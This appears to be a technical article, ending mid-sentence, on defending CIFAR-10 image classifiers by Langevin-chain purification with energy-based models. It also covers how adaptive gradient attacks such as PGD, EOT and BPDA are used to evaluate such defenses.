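# Adaptive attacks on defenses that purify images by Langevin sampling

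## Purification by Langevin sampling and the attacker it must withstand

Adversarial purification is a way to protect an image classifier from deliberate tampering by transforming each image before the classifier sees it. Ideally, the transformation removes whatever an attacker has changed while leaving the subject of the picture recognizable. One family of these defenses uses Langevin sampling, which moves an image in many small steps toward images that a generative model rates as likely, adding a little random noise at each step. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2021), in *Stochastic Security*, built such a defense with 1,500 steps and measured 54.9% accuracy on attacked images. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, reduced the accuracy of a smooth version of the same defense to about 6%. The attacker could alter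 the images by the same amount in both tests, and most of the difference in accuracy comes from how the attacker computed the alterations.

### The attacker

An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly, usually too little for a person to notice, so that a neural network misclassifies it. Most tests of Langevin defenses use CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Each photograph is a list of 3,072 numbers from 0 to 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel. The attacker may change all of these numbers at once, but an ℓ∞ limit caps the change to each at ε = 8/255, or about 3% of the full range. Researchers use this limit by convention so that they can compare defenses, but a real attacker could exceed it.

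The tests also assume a white-box attacker. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes such an attacker as knowing the target's architecture, parameters, training algorithm and data, and treats this as the most rigorous test of robustness. With a purification defense, the attacker also knows the purifier's weights, the number of steps and the amount of noise, but not the random numbers that the defender will draw when the image arrives.

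The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It begins at a random point within the limit around the original image x, then repeats one update:

x̃ ← Π[ x̃ + α · sign ∇L(f(x̃), y) ]

Here f is the classifier, y is the correct label, and L is the loss, which grows as the classifier's output moves away from y. Despite the word "descent" in its name, the attack increases the loss. The gradient ∇L shows which direction to change each number in the image to raise the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction, so each number moves by the same amount α. The projection Π then clips each value to keep it within ε of the original and between 0 and 1. With the common choice α = 2/255, four steps in a constant direction reach the ε limit. A run often has 50 or 100 steps in total, and the remaining steps search among the images within the limit. A variant called APGD sets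 the step sizes automatically.

Evaluators report two figures for a defended classifier. Natural accuracy is the share of unattacked images that it labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly after an attack. Ideally, robust accuracy would count the images for which no permitted change causes an error. An attack cannot establish that, because it tests only the points along its own path through a space of 3,072 dimensions. Any error it finds can be checked, but a better search might find errors that it missed. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, apart from sampling error from testing a few hundred or a few thousand images.

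For defenses that transform the input, this bound has often turned out to be very loose. *EBM Life Cycle* (Hill, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) collects CIFAR-10 results under white-box attacks. PixelDefend, which also cleans images with a generative model, had 95% natural accuracy and 9% robust accuracy. ME-Net, which reconstructs images by matrix estimation, had 94% and 15%. An earlier defense that used Langevin dynamics had robust accuracy below 0.5%. The paper reports that adaptive attacks break nearly all such methods and names the 2021 Langevin defense as a notable exception. All three designers of that defense co-wrote the paper, and one of them, Mitch Hill, later co-wrote the 2026 attack that broke the defense.

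### Energy and the Langevin chain

The generative model in these defenses is an energy-based model (EBM). It is a neural network U that takes an image and returns a single number, the energy, with low energy standing for a likely image. The energy defines a probability density:

p(x) = exp(−U(x)) / Z, where Z = ∫ exp(−U(x)) dx

Computing Z requires integrating over every possible image, which is intractable for a deep network. Langevin sampling avoids this because, as *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models* (2021) explains, it uses the gradient of the log-probability. Since log p(x) = −U(x) − log Z and Z does not depend on x, that gradient is −∇U(x), which can be computed with one backward pass through the network.

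A Langevin chain repeats the following step K times:

x′ = x − (τ²/2) ∇U(x) + τz

The step size is τ, and z is a fresh draw of standard Gaussian noise for each number in the image. The middle term moves the image toward lower energy, and the last term moves it in a random direction. Without the noise, the chain would settle into the nearest energy minimum and stay there, while the gradient keeps the noise from turning the image into static. The coefficients τ²/2 and τ make p the chain's stationary distribution, meaning that a collection of images that follows p still follows p after each step. This is exact only with a further correction that accepts or rejects each step. Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues (2019) note in *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models* that most practitioners omit this correction when the step is small.

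Training uses the same chain and no labels. Each update lowers the energy the network assigns to a batch of real photographs and raises the energy it assigns to a batch of images produced by the chain, so that the two become hard to tell apart by energy.

Realistic images from a short chain are weak evidence that an EBM is fit for purification. Nijkamp and colleagues ran the chains of earlier image models for much longer than in training and found that the samples drifted into oversaturated images with far lower energy than any photograph. Those models had learned to produce chains that pass through realistic images but do not stay there. After 1,500 steps, such a chain would give a classifier images quite unlike its training data. Nijkamp and colleagues fixed this by tuning the noise (a step of about 0.015 worked for 32 × 32 images), continuing the same chains from one training update to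 the next, and using a low learning rate. Their models were the first of this kind whose long-run samples still looked like photographs, which a long-run defense requires.

### Why a long chain might clean an image

Hill, Mitchell and Zhu base their argument on two properties of long chains. The first is memorylessness. Each step depends only on the current image and fresh noise, so the influence of the starting image fades, including the small adversarial perturbation it contains. The second is metastability. Similar-looking images share a basin of low energy, and high-energy barriers separate the basins, so a chain rarely crosses from one to another. This slow mixing is a nuisance for people who want varied samples, but it helps a defender because a picture that begins as a ship should still look like a ship many steps later, and the classifier can still identify it.

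The two properties conflict. If the chain runs until it has fully mixed, its output follows p whatever the input was, and the classifier would return the same average answer for every image, which on ten equally common classes means 10% accuracy. K must therefore be large enough for the perturbation to fade and small enough for the class to survive. The range of suitable values seems to be wide. Hill and colleagues point out that the 2021 models remain stable for 100,000 steps or more, while the defense uses fewer than 2,000. They then trained defensive models whose chains need to stay realistic only over the shorter range.

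It is less clear that the basins line up with the classes, because the model is trained without labels. Nijkamp and colleagues mapped the energy of a model trained on photographs of flowers and found that its basins grouped images into recognizable kinds. This is somewhat encouraging, but the grouping reflects appearance rather than class, and the images were ordinary, unaltered samples.

The argument from metastability also has a gap. Slow mixing preserves whichever basin the chain falls into early on, so if a perturbation pushes an image over the ridge into a neighbouring basin, the chain will preserve the wrong class just as reliably as it would have preserved the right one. A random change of 3% is unlikely to do this, but an attacker who can compute the direction of the ridge has a much better chance, and nothing in the theory of the chain rules it out. Whether 8/255 is enough has to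 be tested by experiment.

### The defense of Hill, Mitchell and Zhu

The 2021 defense combines two separately trained networks, an ordinary classifier f trained on labeled photographs and an EBM trained on the same kind of photographs without labels. At test time, the defense runs the image through K = 1,500 Langevin steps with τ = 0.01, and f classifies the result. T(x) denotes the chain's random output image for input x.

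The energy-based model (EBM) can be trained without the classifier it protects. In principle, one EBM could secure many existing networks, including those with no robustness of their own. Adversarial training, the most successful defense at the time, trains the classifier itself on attacked images, so it must be repeated for each new classifier. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu presented their method as the first transformation able to secure an ordinarily trained classifier.

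Since T(x) is random, so is the label that f gives it, and the same image may come out as a cat on one run and a dog on the next. To obtain a definite prediction, the designers defined the defended classifier as an average over all possible chains:

F(x) = E[ f(T(x)) ]

The output of f here is its vector of logits, the raw class scores before they become probabilities, and the predicted class is the one with the highest average score. F is an ordinary deterministic function of x. Nobody can compute it exactly, so the defender runs H independent chains from the same image and averages:

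F̂(x) = (1/H) · [ f(x̂₁) + … + f(x̂_H) ], with each x̂ a separate draw of T(x)

Averaging scores differs from taking a vote because one chain with a very high score for one class can outweigh several with slightly higher scores for another. The random error of the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√H. Averaging also recovers a good deal of accuracy on clean images. Du and colleagues tested their smooth version of the defense on 510 images and measured 75.88% natural accuracy with one chain per image and 84.51% with 50. The bare classifier labeled 95.10% of the same images correctly, so purification with 50 chains still lowered accuracy by about 10.6 points when there was no attack.

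Purification also takes a lot of computation. The 2021 evaluation used 150 chains of 1,500 steps each for a final prediction, or 225,000 gradient evaluations of the energy network for a single small photograph.

### How much noise the chain adds

If the energy were flat, ∇U would be 0 and the chain would only add noise. The variances of independent noise add, so after 1,500 steps each number in the image would have a variance of 1,500 × 0.01² = 0.15 and a standard deviation of √0.15, or about 0.39. This is about twelve times the largest change the attacker may make to each number, which is 8/255, or about 0.031.

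The comparison depends on the scale of the pixel values. Du and colleagues state the limit for images scaled from 0 to 1, but the EBMs of Nijkamp and colleagues used values from −1 to 1. If τ = 0.01 applies on that wider scale, the attacker's limit doubles to 16/255 and the ratio falls to about six. The smaller ratio is probably the right one, because the step of 0.015 that suited the earlier models is close to 0.01.

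Comparing the two number by number makes the defense look stronger than it is, even at a ratio of six, because the noise is independent from one number to the next while the attacker's changes all work together. A perturbation that uses the full limit everywhere has a total length of 0.031 × √3,072, or about 1.7. Along the perturbation's direction, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.39. The pattern would therefore still stand out at more than four standard deviations (about nine on the wider scale), in a picture that the noise had by then nearly ruined. Because noise alone does not erase the pattern, the gradient term has to do so by repeatedly pulling the image back toward likely photographs, which should not contain it.

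### An attack that ignores the purifier

The simplest test of the defense runs PGD against the classifier f alone, then passes the resulting images through the chain. A very short chain should offer little protection. Ten steps would add noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 × √10, or about 0.032 on the scale from 0 to 1, which almost exactly matches the attacker's limit. In so few steps, the gradient term would barely move the image back toward likely photographs.

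With K = 1,500, Hill, Mitchell and Zhu measured a robust accuracy of 78.91% and a natural accuracy of 84.12%, so the attack lowered the defended classifier's accuracy by only about five percentage points. This is good evidence for the mechanism: perturbations that defeat an ordinary classifier fade over a long Langevin chain well before the image loses its class.

This experiment is a weak test of security because the attacker raised the loss of f, and the defender does not use f on its own. A white-box attacker knows about the chain and would look for changes that survive it, including changes that do not affect the bare classifier but send the chain toward the wrong basin. The figure of 78.91% is therefore a valid but loose upper bound on robust accuracy. The same three researchers obtained 54.9%, 24 points lower, when their attack took the purifier into account. Hill and colleagues state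 that a meaningful evaluation needs an adaptive attack, which is built for the defense at hand with knowledge of both f and T.

In principle, the attacker only has to replace f with F in the PGD update and follow the gradient of the whole system's loss. In practice that gradient is hard to get, partly because the chain is random. Each run from the same image yields a different purified image and a different gradient, so the gradient from a single run may help only against that run's noise. The randomness also makes success harder to judge, since an image that fools the defense once may fail on the next run.

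The other reason is the length of the computation. To learn how a change in the input affects the final label, the attacker has to apply the chain rule backward through 1,500 steps, each of which depends on the one before and itself contains the gradient of a neural network. Standard software stores every intermediate result, so its memory use grows in proportion to K. Averaging over chains multiplies the work. Du and colleagues used 20 chains for each attack gradient and 100 PGD steps, which makes three million Langevin steps per image, not counting the backward computation. They argue that these memory limits led earlier evaluators to use approximate gradients. An attack that follows a poor approximation can make a defense look stronger than it is.

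## Averaging the attack gradient over random chains

The gradient from a single Langevin chain depends partly on the image and partly on that chain's noise, which the defender will not draw again. PGD amplifies the effect of this noise because it keeps only the sign of each number in the gradient. Where the image's contribution is small, the noise can flip the sign, and the attack then moves the corresponding pixel value a full step in the wrong direction.

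Expectation over transformation (EOT) reduces this error by averaging over many random runs. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for physical objects. Earlier adversarial patterns often stopped working when the angle, distance, light or camera changed. The researchers therefore drew new random viewing conditions at each step of the attack and adjusted the pattern to raise the average log-probability of a wrong class. They 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern meant to be classified as a rifle. In 100 photographs from varied viewpoints, the classifier labeled it a rifle 82 times and a turtle twice.

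Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used the method against defenses that add randomness. One of these defenses randomly resizes and zero-pads each image. Its designers had attacked it with a small, fixed set of random patterns, measured 32.8% accuracy, and dismissed a larger average as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues found that this attack had overfitted to the fixed set. They drew fresh patterns at each step and reduced the accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only when all ten runs gave a wrong label. Against another defense, which randomly switches off units in the network, averaging ten gradients per step was enough.

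### Averaging the scores before computing the loss

Against the Langevin defense, the attacker starts H_adv independent chains from the current image, classifies the purified images, averages their logits, computes the loss on that average, and differentiates it with respect to the current image. The next PGD step uses fresh chains. With the usual cross-entropy loss (minus the log-probability of the correct class), the gradient is:

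∇L(F̂(x), y) = (1/H_adv) · Σ J_hᵀ (p̄ − e_y)

Here J_h holds the derivatives of chain h's logits with respect to the image's pixel values. The vector p̄ contains the class probabilities computed from the averaged logits, and the vector e_y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu avoided computing J_h through the whole chain by treating the chain as the identity function in the backward pass.

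An attacker could instead compute a separate loss for each chain and average the losses. The formula then uses each chain's own probabilities p_h in place of p̄, which can give the chains very different weights.

Consider two chains run on a picture of a cat, and a classifier with only the classes "cat" and "dog". A chain's lead is its cat logit minus its dog logit, so the loss at lead m is ln(1 + e^(−m)). Chain A has a lead of 6, and chain B, which is already misclassified, has a lead of −2. The average lead is 2, so the defended classifier correctly outputs "cat". Suppose a permitted change to the image would cut A's lead to 1 but raise B's to −1.5.

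| | Lead of A | Lead of B | Average lead | Loss of averaged logits | Average of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 6 | −2 | 2 | 0.127 | 1.065 |
| After the change | 1 | −1.5 | −0.25 | 0.826 | 1.007 |

The change fools the defense because the average lead falls below zero. The loss of the averaged logits rises more than sixfold, but the average of the losses falls slightly, so an attacker maximizing the average of the losses would reject the change. Cross-entropy is nearly flat for a chain that is confidently right and steep for one that is wrong. At the starting point, a small change in B's lead moves the average of the losses about 356 times as much as the same change in A's lead. The attacker would therefore spend almost all the effort on B, which already gives the wrong answer. The loss of the averaged logits weights both leads equally.

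The average of losses suits some other defenses better, such as one that runs a single chain and returns its label. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which tests purifiers on the inputs of AI agents, averages the loss over noise draws. Either average is a better target for an attack than a single misclassification that happens by chance. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) reports that an attack on the expected loss did far better against random transformations than AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks designed for classifiers without randomness.

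### How many chains the attack needs

The random error in the attack gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/√H_adv, like the error in the defender's average score, so halving it takes four times as many chains. The estimate also has a small bias because p̄ is computed from the same chains, but the bias shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/H_adv.

Averaging can make the gradient signs that PGD uses much more accurate. If the gradient for one pixel value has a Gaussian distribution across chains, with a mean that is a quarter of its standard deviation, one chain gives the right sign about 60% of the time, the average of 16 chains about 84%, and the average of 64 chains about 98%.

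The attack in *Stochastic Security* used 15 chains and 50 PGD steps. With 1,500 Langevin steps per chain, one attempt on one image takes up to 50 × 15 × 1,500 = 1,125,000 Langevin steps, and Hill, Mitchell and Zhu made five attempts from different random starting points. The 15 chains can run in parallel on a graphics card, but the steps within each chain and the PGD steps have to run in order. One evaluation of the full CIFAR-10 test set took about 2.5 days on four consumer graphics cards. Using 150 chains, as the defender does for a final prediction, would have taken ten times as much computation and reduced the random error to about a third.

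To see whether 15 chains were enough, the researchers tested different numbers of chains on the same 1,000 test images. The attack was near full strength at 15 to 20 chains and stopped improving at 20 to 30. They acknowledge that the attack is slightly weaker with 15 chains, though the five attempts probably narrow this gap. Extra PGD steps also added little. With 20 chains, most successful attacks took no more than 50 steps, and a small number took up to a few hundred. Some of the late successes are probably due to random variation in the defender's prediction.

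These measurements show that random error was no longer limiting the attack much, but a much stronger attack may still have been possible, because averaging doesn't remove systematic error. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu used the identity approximation throughout, so the plateau is the limit of that approximate attack. Du and colleagues used 20 chains with full gradients when they brought the smooth version of the defense down to about 6%. Judging by the 2021 measurements, going from 15 chains to 20 could explain very little of the drop from 54.9%. Twenty chains may be too few for a full gradient, which may vary more from chain to chain than the approximation does.

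The number of chains needed also differs between defenses. *DRIFT* (2025) tested another randomized defense with 5, 10 and 20 samples per step. At ε = 8/255, going from 5 to 20 samples lowered robust accuracy by about 19 points, and 6.34 of those points came from going from 10 to 20. At ε = 1/255, going from 10 to 20 lowered it by only 1.06 points. The number of PGD steps needed also differs between defenses. When *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* extended its attack on 20 web pages to 180 steps and added a further APGD run, one purifier's accuracy fell by 2.5 points and another's by 15.

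Evaluators have divided their computation differently between attack steps and random runs. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, attacked the score-based purifier ADP with 10 steps of APGD and 200 random runs at each step. That makes 2,000 gradients per image, the same number that Du and colleagues used with 100 steps and 20 chains. Using 200 runs per step is practical because ADP purifies an image in about ten updates.

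Even a perfect average differs from the gradient for the particular noise the defender will draw. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) found an average correlation of only 0.17 between the two for purifiers based on diffusion models, which are networks trained to remove noise from images. The paper concludes that EOT resembles an attack transferred from one random setting to another. This matters most when the defender relies on a single run. If the defender averages 150 chains, any particular draw has little effect, so the average gradient is the right one to follow. Even the 0.17 correlation is well above chance, since two unrelated random directions in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image typically have a correlation of about 0.02 in magnitude.

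### Whether the attacker needs to average at all

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues challenged the assumption that randomness defeats ordinary PGD (*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, 2022). They attacked five defenses that other researchers had broken with repeated sampling at each step, but used one sample per step and changed only settings such as the number of steps and the step size.

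| Defense | Gradients per image, with averaging | Success | Gradients per image, without averaging | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random rescaling and padding | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Random pruning of activations | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Discontinuous activation function | 100,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Statistical test for adversarial images | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

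Ordinary PGD already averages over random chains, because each step draws new randomness and errors in opposite directions partly cancel as the steps add up. Smaller steps help by spreading the average over more gradients. At 2/255 per step, a pixel value can cross its whole permitted range in eight steps, so its final position reflects only the last few gradients. At 0.5/255, crossing the range takes 32 steps. Gao and colleagues found that PGD without EOT worked better with small steps and PGD with EOT worked better with larger ones.

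Averaging at each step becomes worthwhile when the defense is random enough. Gao and colleagues tested randomized smoothing, a defense that takes a vote over many copies of the image with Gaussian noise added. With a noise standard deviation of 0.25, ordinary PGD did well if run long enough. At 0.5, an attack with 100 steps and 10 samples per step succeeded on 40.3% of images, compared with 34.8% for an attack with 1,000 steps and one sample per step. Both attacks tried to force a particular wrong class, which is harder than causing any error.

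The Langevin chain probably falls near this boundary. Its noise alone would add up to a standard deviation of roughly 0.2 to 0.4, but the comparison is rough because the energy gradient removes much of the noise before the image reaches the classifier. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu varied the number of chains and the number of steps separately, so their results don't show whether 750 steps with one chain each would match 50 steps with 15 chains each.

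### Whether the argument against randomness reaches a 1,500-step chain

Gao and colleagues also argue that randomness gives no lasting protection, even in large amounts. Scrambling the input lowers the classifier's accuracy, so the designer has to make the classifier less sensitive to the scrambling. They call this insensitivity invariance and prove for a simple model that robustness strictly falls as invariance rises.

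Each input in the model is a single number drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and a mean of −1 for one class and +1 for the other. The undefended classifier uses only the number's sign. The attacker may shift the number by 1, and the defense adds Gaussian noise with mean 1 and standard deviation 1.

| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Share of correct answers that survive the attack |
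|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 59.4% |
| Noise, original threshold | 71.1% | 70.4% |
| Noise, threshold moved to fit the noisy data | 76.0% | 65.8% |
| Majority vote over many noise draws | 84.1% | 59.4% |

The noise seems to help at first, but the benefit shrinks as the designer restores accuracy, and the vote removes it. The apparent benefit also depends on using a measure that leaves out inputs the classifier gets wrong without an attack. Multiplying the two columns gives the share of all inputs that the classifier labels correctly both before and after the attack, which is 50% in every row.

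An appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* extends the argument to DiffPure, a purifier that adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model. The denoising restores invariance much as retraining does, so a perfect denoiser should leave the defended classifier as vulnerable as the original. Gao and colleagues could not practically test this because attacking eight CIFAR-10 images took several hours. They warned that DiffPure's own evaluation, which used 100 PGD steps and 20 to 30 samples per step, might be too weak, and the 2021 attack on the Langevin defense was even smaller.

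The theorem does not cover a long Langevin chain. Its proof assumes that the noise is independent of the input, so that a vote returns the original classifier's answer. The chain's movement depends on the image through ∇U, and averaging over chains does not recover the original classifier. In the 2021 tests, the PGD attack that ignored the purifier reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to 0% but lowered the defended classifier's by only about five points. Gao and colleagues allow for such a defense, since they suggest that future designs vary their output only on adversarial inputs.

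Their broader warning that randomness alone gives no protection fits the Langevin results. Chains of 100 steps or fewer are also random, and Hill, Mitchell and Zhu found that they gave almost no robustness. Any protection from the long chain must therefore come from where it moves an attacked image on average. An attacker whose gradient accounts for the chain's movement can try to change that destination.

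## Treating the chain as the identity in the backward pass

An attacker can account for a purifier with the least computation by running it in full when computing the loss and leaving it out when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues introduced this technique in 2018 as backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), for defenses that contain a step with no useful derivative. The attacker picks a differentiable function whose output resembles that step's output, runs the real step in the forward pass, and uses the function's derivative in the backward pass.

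One defense that Athalye and colleagues attacked, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones, with a one for every threshold below the value. Each entry is a step function, so its derivative is zero wherever it exists and PGD gets no useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues replaced the step at threshold t with the ramp min(max(x − t, 0), 1) in the backward pass. Their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at a limit of about 8/255, where the designers' own attack had left 50%.

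The forward pass still has to run the actual purification chain. Using the stand-in in both passes made the attack on thermometer encoding many times less effective and the attack on PixelDefend completely ineffective. An attacker who computes the loss on a stand-in finds images that fool the stand-in but may not fool the actual defense.

### From the chain rule to the identity

For one fixed draw of the noise, let z = T(x) be the purified image and J_T the matrix of derivatives of T. The chain rule gives:

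∇ₓ L(f(T(x)), y) = J_T(x)ᵀ · ∇_z L(f(z), y), at z = T(x)

The second factor takes one backward pass through the classifier. The expensive part is J_T. If the purifier returns something close to its input, so that T(x) ≈ x, the attacker can treat T as the identity function, whose derivative is the identity matrix:

∇ₓ L(f(T(x)), y) ≈ ∇_z L(f(z), y), at z = T(x)

The attacker purifies the image, works out how the purified image should change to raise the loss, and makes that change to the original image instead. The backward pass takes the same amount of compute whether the chain has ten steps or 1,500, and the attacker does not have to store any intermediate images.

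PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so the identity approximation does not affect the attack when the purifier shrinks every change by the same factor. Errors at different PGD steps can also cancel, although Athalye and colleagues found that BPDA often needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients.

The condition T(x) ≈ x does not by itself justify using the identity in the backward pass, because the attack depends on how T(x) changes when x changes. A defense that rounds pixel values to 64 levels moves no value by more than about 2/255. Its exact derivative is zero almost everywhere, but its output does follow the input over the attacker's range of 16/255, so the identity is a better guide than the exact derivative. An ideal purifier that turns every attacked image back into the original also keeps its output within 8/255 of its input, but the identity is completely wrong for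 it because none of the attacker's changes reach the classifier.

Treating the chain as the identity hurts an attack most when the purifier removes some changes and lets others through. Suppose a purifier erases 95% of any difference between two neighbouring pixel values but preserves their average, much as smoothing does. At the purified image, the loss rises by 4 for each unit added to the first value and falls by 2 for each unit added to the second. The identity attack therefore raises the first value and lowers the second. The purifier removes nearly all of that contrast, so the loss rises by only 0.3 per unit of change to each value. Raising both values would increase the loss by 2 per unit, almost seven times as fast. As long as these slopes hold, the identity attack won't find the better direction by using more PGD steps or more chains.

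### Why a long chain strains the approximation

PixelDefend searches for a likelier image only within ε of its input, whereas the Langevin chain has no such limit. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu consider the lack of a limit essential, because a boundary around the attacked image would preserve part of the perturbation however long the chain ran. They justify treating the chain as the identity by arguing that a purifier keeps the picture's main features. But this treatment assumes that small changes to the input survive all 1,500 steps intact, while their defense relies on those changes fading. If the energy network has piecewise-linear activations, the identity is the chain's exact derivative, but a derivative at one point may still poorly predict the effect of a 2/255 change after 1,500 steps.

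An appendix to *Stochastic Security* nearly concedes this. It reports the chain's maximal Lyapunov exponent at different noise strengths, which is positive when tiny differences between two trajectories grow exponentially. At the noise level the defense uses, the exponent was just above zero, so the chain is slightly chaotic. The appendix argues that the chain therefore magnifies the small changes between one attack step and the next, which keeps BPDA from getting an informative gradient.

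They present this as a strength of the defense. To me it reads more like a warning.

A gradient attack would struggle to differentiate through a long Langevin chain, but this doesn't show that no adversarial image exists within the perturbation limit. Athalye and colleagues list long loops of network evaluations among the causes of misleading gradients, which create a false sense of security.

### The 2021 attack, step by step

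The attack in *Stochastic Security* combines BPDA with averaging over random chains (EOT). For each test image it runs as follows:

1. Run 150 chains from the unaltered image and average the logits. If the label is wrong, the image already counts as an error.
2. Choose a random starting point within the limit of 8/255.
3. Run 15 chains of 1,500 steps from the current image, classify the 15 purified images, average their logits and compute the loss.
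4. Differentiate the loss with respect to each purified image and average the 15 gradients.
5. If the averaged logits in step 3 gave a wrong label, run 150 chains from the same attacked image. If these also give a wrong label, the attack has succeeded and stops.
6. Otherwise, use the average gradient for one PGD update with α = 2/255 and return to step 3.

The attack makes up to 50 such updates. In the gradient formula for averaged logits, the only change is that J_h, the derivative of chain h's logits with respect to the attacked image, gives way to J_f(x̂_h), the derivative with respect to the purified image:

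direction = sign Σ_h J_f(x̂_h)ᵀ (p̄ − e_y)

The 15 purified images differ in detail, so their gradients probably agree best about features that every chain preserves.

Hill, Mitchell and Zhu ran this attack from five random starting points on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Accuracy fell from 84.12% to 54.90%, so the attack succeeded on about 35% of the images that the defense had classified correctly.

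They compared this result with three forms of adversarial training: the standard method of Madry and colleagues (2018), a modified version by Zhang and colleagues (2019), and one by Carmon and colleagues (2019) that also uses unlabeled images. The same table included the earlier purifiers PixelDefend, ME-Net and MALADE, the last of which is also based on Langevin dynamics.

| Defense | Attack | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
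|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run Langevin chain | BPDA+EOT | 84.12% | 54.90% |
| Adversarial training, Madry | PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial training, Zhang | PGD | 84.9% | 56.43% |
| Adversarial training, Carmon | PGD | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| ME-Net | BPDA+EOT | 94% | 15% |
| PixelDefend | BPDA | 95% | 9% |
| MALADE | PGD | not given | 0.48% |

The long chain beat standard adversarial training by about nine points, but the comparison is uneven. PGD against an adversarially trained network follows the exact gradient of a deterministic function, while BPDA+EOT follows an approximation, so the upper bound on robust accuracy may well be looser for the Langevin chain than for adversarial training.

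The ranking changed when the limit applied to the total length of the perturbation (the ℓ2 norm) instead of the change to each pixel value. The Langevin defense then outperformed even the method of Carmon and colleagues. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu suggest this is because adversarial training prepares a network for one particular attack, whereas their defense isn't trained on any attack.

With the same settings, they measured 92.23% natural and 67.55% robust accuracy on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, natural accuracy under the defense was only 51.66%. They judged the defense effective on both datasets, but noted that steadier chains would help when a classifier relies on precise details.

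### What longer chains change

Hill, Mitchell and Zhu also attacked 1,000 images at a range of chain lengths, using seven chains per gradient instead of 15 to save time. Beyond 100 steps, robust accuracy rose gradually until it levelled off at around 2,000 steps. Longer chains reduced natural accuracy, from 95.86% after ten steps to 84.12% after 1,500. They chose 1,500 steps as a compromise between robustness, natural accuracy and computation.

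When the same energy network was trained with a different optimizer, so that its long chains produced oversaturated images, the defense reached neither high natural accuracy nor high robust accuracy. Two earlier energy-based models with the same flaw did poorly even against an attack that ignored the purifier. With 1,500 steps, their accuracies were 37.5% and 23.8%.

A longer chain raises measured robust accuracy in two ways. It cleans the image better, and it gives changes to the input more time to fade or scatter, which makes the identity a worse approximation for the attacker to use in the backward pass. An experiment that uses only BPDA cannot separate the two effects.

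The identity approximation works well against some short purification loops. AID-Purifier, which takes about ten steps within a fixed distance of the input, had 43.8% accuracy when Croce and colleagues attacked it with APGD and BPDA. The adversarially trained classifier behind it had 49.3% on its own, so the purifier reduced robustness. The same researchers warn that the approximation can be weaker against purifiers that run many iterations.

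### Why the result carried weight

By 2021, BPDA and EOT had a strong record. Athalye and colleagues had examined nine defenses from a leading 2018 conference, found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and completely circumvented six of them. Treating the defense as the identity in the backward pass was enough to defeat JPEG compression and a reduction in colour depth. For two defenses that randomly rebuilt parts of the image, combining BPDA with EOT reduced accuracy to 0%.

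PixelDefend is the closest of these cases to the Langevin defense. The PixelDefend paper reported 46% accuracy and dismissed an attack through the whole purifier, citing vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required. BPDA avoided both problems and reduced accuracy to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier did not make the classifier more robust.

In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues used BPDA+EOT against ME-Net in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu considered ME-Net similar to their own method and described BPDA+EOT as the strongest known attack on defenses of this type. Compared with the earlier results, 54.90% looked like a real exception.

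They also had some reason to distrust differentiating through the whole chain. The designers of the two earlier energy-based models had done this with their short chains, yet attacking the classifier without purification proved as effective or much more so. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu suspected that the second derivatives involved were obscuring the gradient.

Their own adaptive attack did 24 points better than an attack that ignores the defense. When gradients are badly misleading, the attack that ignores the defense often does better. The result therefore rules out a gradient that is worse than useless, but the gradient could still be much weaker than the best available.

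BPDA had also left an earlier purification defense, Defense-GAN, with 55% accuracy. Defense-GAN replaces an image of a handwritten digit with a similar one from a generative network. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial images among that network's own outputs. A perfect purifier would return these images unchanged, so the principle of the defense offered no protection. The real purifier found matching images only approximately, and this imperfection disrupted the attack, so BPDA succeeded on only 45% of images.

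Researchers later used long-run purification to compare energy-based models. In *Stochastic Security as a Performance Metric for Quantum-enhanced Generative AI*, Crum, Sunny and colleagues (2025) examined whether faster sampling on future quantum computers would improve these models. They trained five models with different numbers of Langevin steps, tested how well each protected a separately trained classifier, and found that more training steps gave better protection. This comparison depends on the attack being about equally effective against all five models.

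### Gradients from images along the way

The standard identity attack uses the classifier's gradient only at the end of purification. Croce and colleagues also used the intermediate images. They attacked a 2020 defense by Shi, Holtz and Mishne that adjusts an image so that the classifier gives similar outputs for two altered copies of it. The defense takes five gradient steps under each of eleven limits on how much the image may change, then keeps the most consistent result.

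At each attack step, Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients over the successive images x₁, …, xₙ:

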